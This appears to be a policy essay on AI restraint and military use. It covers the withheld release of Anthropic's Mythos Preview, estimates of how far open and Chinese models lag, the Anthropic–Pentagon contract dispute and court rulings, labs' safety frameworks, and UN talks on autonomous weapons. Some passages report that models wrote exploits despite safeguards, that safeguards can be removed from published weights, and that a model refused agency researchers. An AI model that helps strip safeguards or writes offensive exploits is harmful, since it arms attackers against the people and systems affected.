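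Anthropic's policy made China somewhat safer in one respect. The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux have fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in April, and those repairs protect Chinese machines as well as American ones. In Jervis's account, this kind of help makes restraint less dangerous for a rival. But Chinese officials could not check what else the model had found. For many flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a code that will later let it prove what it knew and when, and promised the details once a repair was ready. This is normal and responsible practice, but until the repair arrives, a foreign government knows only that an American company has found another way to break into someone's computers.

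### Did Chinese labs copy the caution?

There is weak evidence that the idea of restricted release has spread to China. In August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, proposed a tiered system in which access to a future model would depend on its power and risks. The Business Times also reports that Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to limit the dangers of their increasingly powerful models.

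A proposal from a state-linked account falls far short of a company giving up sales. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's example influenced the proposal, because a government that already supervises its AI companies closely has its own reasons to want a say in who uses their models.

Moonshot, by contrast, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, or from attacking a simulated network. Forkast (2026) pointed out that publishing the weights would let users remove the remaining safeguards. Moonshot had set the 27 July deadline before the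 assessment appeared, so its plan to publish was not a response to the findings.

American restrictions may have made releasing open models more profitable for Chinese labs. Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, argued after the June suspension that Chinese labs, whose models were already cheaper, could now also claim to be more reliable. A customer who has downloaded a model need not worry that the US government will switch it off.

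### Estimating the delay

A foreign military has to wait only until the quickest route to an equivalent model opens. Let *B* be the time until its state builds one, *O* the time until someone publishes one with open weights, and *C* the time until the state copies or steals one. The delay is then

*D* = min(*B*, *O*, *C*).

For China, *B* is probably no longer than *O*, because Chinese labs make the leading open models and the government could ask them for one before it is released. A state without strong labs would usually depend on *O*.

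Without the restriction, the delay would have been close to zero. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Chinese businesses, including large technology companies, were already getting around Anthropic's ban on their use of its ordinary models. Anthropic has since begun asking some customers for a government ID card and a photograph, but determined users would probably have reached Mythos soon after a general release.

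No one can observe *B* directly, so the best guide to it is how far published Chinese and open models lag behind the best American ones. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, open models have trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. On hacking tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. Some American officials and industry figures quoted in the Liberty Times article thought the American lead over China might have grown from about six months to between nine and twelve.

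The table shows when a rival would match Mythos Preview if each of these lags applied from the announcement on 7 April.

| Source | What it compares | Lag | Equivalent expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |
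| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months | December 2026 |
| Officials quoted in 自由時報 | The United States and China, overall impression | 9 to 12 months | January to April 2027 |

Anthropic's own forecast is close to the later dates. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

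The shortest estimate already looks too low. Kimi K3, released a little over three months after Mythos Preview's announcement, completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. The joint assessment tested it on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and it never ran code of its choice on the target. The best American models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

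By mid-October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that gap is counted back from mid-October, closed models reached this level between mid-March and mid-April, so GLM-5.3 may have been roughly level with Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI counted from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the restriction denied an equivalent for six months to a year to a state that had to rely on open or Chinese models.

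However, similar models soon followed Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. AISI and CAISI tested the American models in their July assessment with some safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would have got less help. But for a military that could get round those safeguards, the delay from withholding Mythos Preview may have been three months or less.

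### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. On the long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest cyber model even at its release. AISI trusted the short tasks more because it had many more of them, but long attacks are closer to what a military hacker does.

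Results also depend on whether developers could have seen the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that held for Epoch AI's general figure, four months would become nearly eight. The analysis also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because people often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a poorly configured server can make a model look worse than it is.

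CAISI compared only the most capable models that companies had publicly released, so its comparison could not show how far Chinese labs were behind the models that American labs withheld. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief, a national security site, that China also runs models that are not publicly available, and that the real gap could be smaller or larger than it appears.

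Past lags may also be a poor guide after a sudden jump in capability. AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Officials' higher estimates partly reflect those gains.

Withholding may lengthen the lag. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which Moonshot denies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would have contained little worth copying on the subject. Exploit writing may simply be harder to learn, but the filtering explanation fits Zhipu's failure to copy Fable's cyber abilities.

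A given lag also matters more when the field is progressing faster. AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A model seven months behind has a little over half the leader's ability at the slower rate and about a third at the faster one.

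### The risk of theft

All these estimates hold only if nobody steals the model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil it, but a single theft would end the delay no matter how far behind the Chinese labs were.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would need nine months to build an equivalent model, and that there is a 20% chance that the withheld model is stolen after three months. The expected delay is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9, or 7.8 months. If the chance of theft is 50%, the expected delay falls to six months. Each new partner with access is another place the model could be stolen from, so giving more defenders access probably makes better use of the delay but also shortens it.

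### Months of delay and years of military procurement

According to The Cipher Brief, armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, so an American lead of three to six months means almost nothing in military terms. The same objection could be made to a delay of that length.

The objection is strongest when an army can prepare before it has the model. If a weapons programme needs three years to integrate and test its software, and its engineers cannot start without the withheld model, a nine-month delay in getting it postpones the weapon from 36 months to 45. If they can start with a weaker model and replace it later, the weapon still arrives after 36 months. Engineers usually can do this, because one language model is fairly easy to swap for another. A lab's release decisions also do not affect speed of deployment, access to operational data or integration with command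 systems, which Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief are what matter once models are good enough.

Restricted release delays a foreign military most in hacking, the field where Mythos was strongest. A hacking unit that needs only a month to adapt a new model would have to wait for most of those nine months, whatever it did in advance. It has no factory to build and can use the model over an ordinary computer network, so it could otherwise have used the model during that time.

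How much that helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. In June Anthropic said the main difficulty was now confirming flaws, reporting them and getting the repairs installed, which people were doing much more slowly than the model was finding new ones. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview or were about to receive it.

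## Do the labs' limits hold against their own governments and their rivals?

Chinese officials who asked why Anthropic would not let them use Mythos could read in the press that American intelligence already had it. A foreign state will judge a lab's caution partly by what the armed forces of the lab's home country do with the technology. A public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 showed this in unusual detail. Anthropic kept two limits on military use at great risk to its business. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, while one of its agencies kept testing Anthropic's strongest model against foreign networks.

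### The two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

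In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic cut 25 pages of restrictions to two restrictions that it refused to drop, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake might do. Only the weapons limit matters much to a foreign army, since the surveillance limit protects Americans. The weapons limit rests on the shortcomings of present models, so Anthropic could drop it without contradicting itself when the models improve.

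The limits were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic had no access to them. So even while both limits were in force, the company could not have told a foreign government whether the Pentagon was complying with them.

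### The ultimatum and the blacklist

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats treated the company as both a danger and essential to national security.

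Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

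The orders to contractors kept changing. In court the Justice Department retreated from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records the department's assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. In mid-July several of the largest contractors received a letter telling them to remove Anthropic products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later the Pentagon told them they didn't have to do so immediately, though it might reverse this advice depending on the litigation.

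The US military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began when the United States and Israel attacked the day after Hegseth's deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September. Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the same BBC report, adds that Claude and other language models helped to identify potential targets from satellite images and drone footage. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons allowed this kind of help as long as people made the decisions.

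In September the Pentagon was moving its last classified work to other frontier models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October, more than seven months after Hegseth's order, it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove such a tool once a larger system depends on it. Replacing a language model may therefore take longer in a large military system than it does for most customers, although some of the delay probably came from people who wanted to keep Claude.

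### Two courts, two explanations

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, and it had dropped the main allegation, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. She barred the government from enforcing the measures, but confirmed that the Pentagon may buy AI from anyone it likes.

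The case under the second law went to a different court, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April its judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's supply of AI during a war, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

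Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law before Judge Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the one in the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The appeals court decided that the Pentagon did not need to show hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic worked promptly to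 fix the problem.

The judges also disagreed about motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations and saw no causal connection between it and Anthropic's public statements.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government urged it to refuse on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In late November, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under one law, but an injunction stopped it from doing so under the other.

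### Mythos at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's electronic spying agency. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports that the agency was using Mythos Preview by April, while the Pentagon's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt it, though TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* says it was unclear whether they took part in live operations.

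Later that month parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency nevertheless continued to test versions of Mythos. Officials told the New York Times that it was looking for weaknesses in American military networks and in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One official who had recently left the government compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon's October statement mentioned no exception for the NSA, so it is unclear whether these tests have continued.

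None of this broke Anthropic's two limits. Before the dispute began, the company had allowed national security customers to conduct offensive cyber operations, and The Decoder suggests that it saw no conflict because its demands had always been about protecting American citizens. For a Chinese official, however, this is the worst combination, because Anthropic had refused China access to the model while an American spy agency was trying it out on Chinese networks.

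### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made the argument more calmly in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the argument that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a danger even if it means no harm. As a practical example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the company's limits.

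This is a good argument against letting a company supervise operations. Amodei is not an elected official, and commanders don't want to have to call a supplier during an attack. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A government that dislikes a seller's terms can protect its authority by buying elsewhere, without blacklisting the seller.

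The argument also depends on the law being adequate. If Amodei is right that the law on surveillance has not caught up with AI, a promise to use Claude lawfully permits much that Congress never considered. Other countries have a further reason for doubt, because a government can usually change or reinterpret the law it promises to obey.

Seventeen former national security officials, who served presidents of both parties, warned that the appeals ruling would discourage labs from adopting any safeguards. They argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get it blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if a court let them take full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, which gives every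 other lab a rough idea of what a refusal could cost.

### What the other labs accepted

The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI during the dispute. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so the three companies presumably accepted it.

OpenAI says that it secured exclusions very similar to Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the national security principles that OpenAI published in July. According to OpenAI, its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for high-stakes automated decisions, or "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Google and xAI are not known for taking a comparable stand, and Hegseth's remark about suppliers who never raised such concerns suggests that they did not push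 for similar limits.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, it is unclear why the Pentagon accepted roughly the same terms from OpenAI that it blacklisted Anthropic for demanding. The exclusions in OpenAI's contracts may only restate what the Pentagon already considers unlawful or against its own policy, in which case they add little. In a memo to his staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". Alternatively, the Pentagon may have blacklisted Anthropic to punish its public criticism, as Judge Lin concluded, rather than because of the terms. Outsiders would need the full contracts to tell.

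### Promises that companies withdrew

OpenAI's usage policy once went further than either set of exclusions, prohibiting all "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then removed those words and kept a narrower ban on using its products to develop or use weapons. Within about two years it was supplying AI to the Pentagon under contract.

Google's reversal took longer. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, the company let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

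Google's earlier refusal did not stop Maven. Palantir and others took over the work, and by 2026 the project had become the platform on which the military ran Claude. Google's employees made a significant change to what their own company did for about seven years, but a rival army would have noticed little difference.

### Clauses about competitors

Several safety frameworks have a similar weakness in relation to rivals, because they allow a lab to relax its safeguards if competitors do not hold back. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep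 its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year says its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, has moved in the same direction. In a footnote to the second version, from 2024, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, its own contribution to the risk would be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, by coincidence the day Amodei met Hegseth. It dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead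 over a competitor.

Such clauses have a sensible reason behind them. As Bostrom argued, a developer can wait only when it is well ahead. But at most one lab can have a significant lead over all the others, and in a close race none does. If every lab adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause in a close race, where Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expect the most corner-cutting.

A Chinese planner could reasonably read the condition as a promise that an American lab will hold back only while America is comfortably ahead, which would lapse if China caught up. To reassure China, a conditional promise would also have to commit American developers to more restraint if Chinese developers showed restraint, and none of these clauses does that.

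They also leave out secret military work. OpenAI's clause depends on a competitor releasing a system, which everyone can see. A lab that relaxes its safeguards for fear of falling behind a foreign army's programme has to rely on its own government's intelligence estimates, which other countries can't check.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an external auditor and form a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

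None of these reported terms limits what armed forces may do with a model. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures while the Pentagon uses that company's model to choose targets. The accord does show that Anthropic's dispute was mainly with one department. Amodei met Trump twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

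### What a rival government can infer

Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal in Scharre's sense, so a rival can reasonably conclude that the company meant what it said about its two limits. But the rival is more concerned with the United States than with the company, and the government's response is probably stronger evidence about the United States than the refusal is.

In the earlier illustration, seeing a lab hold back raised a rival's estimate of the chance of restraint from one half to two-thirds. Suppose that a restrained state would blacklist such a lab 10% of the time and a racing state 40% of the time. Once the rival sees the blacklist, its estimate falls to one-third, below the original one half.

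How far the estimate should fall depends on why the Pentagon acted. If Judge Lin is right that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, the blacklist is mostly evidence about American politics rather than weapons. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the dispute was over a contract term, the blacklist shows that the Pentagon strongly wanted no company limits on autonomous weapons. It still doesn't show that the Pentagon was about to build such weapons with Claude, since armed forces like to keep options they never use.

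A rival can be more confident that the Pentagon can replace a lab that refuses. The Pentagon replaced Google on Maven and replaced Claude in its classified systems, so one lab's refusal is poor evidence that the American military lacks a capability. Refusal of the same use by all the leading labs would be much stronger evidence, but the appeals ruling makes a joint refusal harder to maintain.

American officials can infer even less about China from the behaviour of Chinese labs. The public knows about Anthropic's limits because the company could sue the US government and a judge published the evidence. A Chinese lab that objected to a military contract would have much less opportunity to say so publicly, so the absence of public disputes is weak evidence that Chinese labs accept whatever the PLA asks of them.

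## What have states themselves agreed about military AI?

A company's behaviour is only indirect evidence of what its country's army will do. Governments can also seek promises of restraint directly from rivals, and they have exchanged quite a few since 2023. There is an American declaration, a series of summits, several United Nations resolutions, a long negotiation in Geneva and some understandings between Washington and Beijing. Nearly all of these are voluntary, and none gives a state the right to inspect another's military AI. The United States and Russia have opposed the most demanding proposals.

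### The American declaration of 2023

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Russia, India and Israel do not appear in the list of endorsers that the U.S. State Department (2023) published in November 2023, and China did not endorse the declaration either.

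*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), is the best guide to what the declaration's drafters meant. Steene and Jenks both worked for the American military, and Steene helped to develop the declaration. Its ten measures include that states should review their systems for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, test all systems throughout their working lives, be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, and train operators not to accept a machine's recommendations without thinking. The measures apply to all military AI, from payroll software to weapons.

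The declaration creates no legal obligations, and nobody outside a state checks whether it complies. One measure calls for military AI that auditors can examine, but Steene and Jenks explain that the auditors are to be the state's own defence staff and that the drafters did not mean to give anyone else access. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, so a rival learns only what those states choose to publish.

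The declaration was supposed to lead to further work, and in March 2024 officials from 60 countries met in Washington and planned three working groups. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that this work stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. That was about two years after the declaration, and it bore out Jervis's warning that leaders cannot bind their successors.

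### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Hague meeting was also the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series the Netherlands began. Each summit has produced a document for states to endorse. The United States and China endorsed the first, along with about 50 other countries, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. More than 60 countries endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Just Security attributes this mainly to a passage about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

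The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its document, *Pathways to Action*, on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 and includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia or Israel.

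Much of the document, published as REAIM (2026), repeats the American declaration's advice on testing, training and legal review. It goes further on confidence-building measures, which are steps short of a treaty that make states less likely to misread each other. States may share their policies and methods of assessing risk, hold joint exercises, set up ways to communicate in a crisis, and explore visits to one another's facilities. Such visits would be the closest thing to inspection in any of these agreements, but they are voluntary, and the host can refuse on grounds of national security.

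The expert commission that advised the summits made five main recommendations. RSIS notes that the states left out three of them, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for dialogue.

Disagreement about AI explains only part of the fall in signatures. Delegates told Reuters (in a report carried by Dawn) that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. But the American refusal to sign fits a wider change in US policy. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

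China says it supports the principle of restraint. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes the head of China's delegation, Li Chijiang, as saying that weapons must always remain under human control and that China would not engage in an AI arms race. He also said China would keep introducing AI into its armed forces. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, gave several reasons why China did not sign the declaration. He thought its wording was vague and likely to preserve the West's lead, and he wrote that China needed room to develop its own military AI.

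Jin also wrote that states fear their rivals will cheat on rules that nobody can verify, and called this a prisoner's dilemma. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used the same term at the summit. But the same fear exists in the assurance game, where each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Better information would help only in that case, and neither Jin nor Brekelmans said whether governments are in that position.

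In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn advise the middle powers to keep cooperating without worrying too much about whether the United States and China take part. Armies want to know how to use AI safely, and smaller countries could learn much from each other. That seems right, but the participating countries would mostly be reassuring others that were not very worried about them.

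### Votes at the United Nations

All UN members can vote in the General Assembly and in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Their resolutions show what governments are willing to support in public, but they are not binding. The table gives four of the main votes. The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the 2025 figures from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2026 figures from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

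| Resolution | For | Against | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (First Committee) | 164 | 5 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons, 2025 | 118 | 9 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
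| Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, 2026 (First Committee) | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The number of supporters hardly changed, but the United States became an opponent. It was not among the opponents in 2023, and it had supported an earlier version of the resolution on military AI before voting against the 2025 version. According to Just Security, the administration objected that the resolution could lead to a global regime with central control over the technology and over American forces. That fear seems out of proportion, since the resolution's main practical effect was to arrange some informal discussions in Geneva.

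China abstained on a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Another resolution demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state, which includes China, either opposed that resolution or abstained.

### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

The most formal negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention for about 13 years. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

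States had made some progress by autumn 2026. On 4 September, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* says the agreed text included a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which had been one of the main disputes. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" but thought it still left room for action at the Convention's five-yearly review conference in November.

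Campaigners wanted that conference to give negotiators one year to write a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. After five days of talks that ended early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether the instrument should bind states.

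The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" a pact instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, as did Israel, according to Khaama Press's summary of Reuters reporting. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays The Guardian's account, says Russia drew out the talks to prevent tighter limits. It also lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one. Ukraine relies heavily on drones in its war with Russia,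 so a state can evidently need such weapons badly and still be open to rules about them. News reports say little about what China did at the conference.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, but acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the states had failed to agree to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

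Two years ago, states had no agreed text on which to base a protocol. Now they have one that the United States and Russia accepted. But both accepted it before anyone had decided that it would be binding, and either can still refuse to be bound by it in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could take it to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The rules would probably be stronger, but fewer major military powers would join, as happened with the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions. Anyone who mainly wants to restrain a rival great power may be better served by a modest treaty that the rival has signed than by a strict one that it ignores.

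### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The statement was one sentence long and included no way to verify compliance. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul document because of a passage on the same subject. In 2025, China abstained on a General Assembly resolution demanding human control of nuclear command, and the United States voted against it. Since both governments had already accepted the principle between themselves, they may have objected more to other states setting conditions on their arsenals than to the principle.

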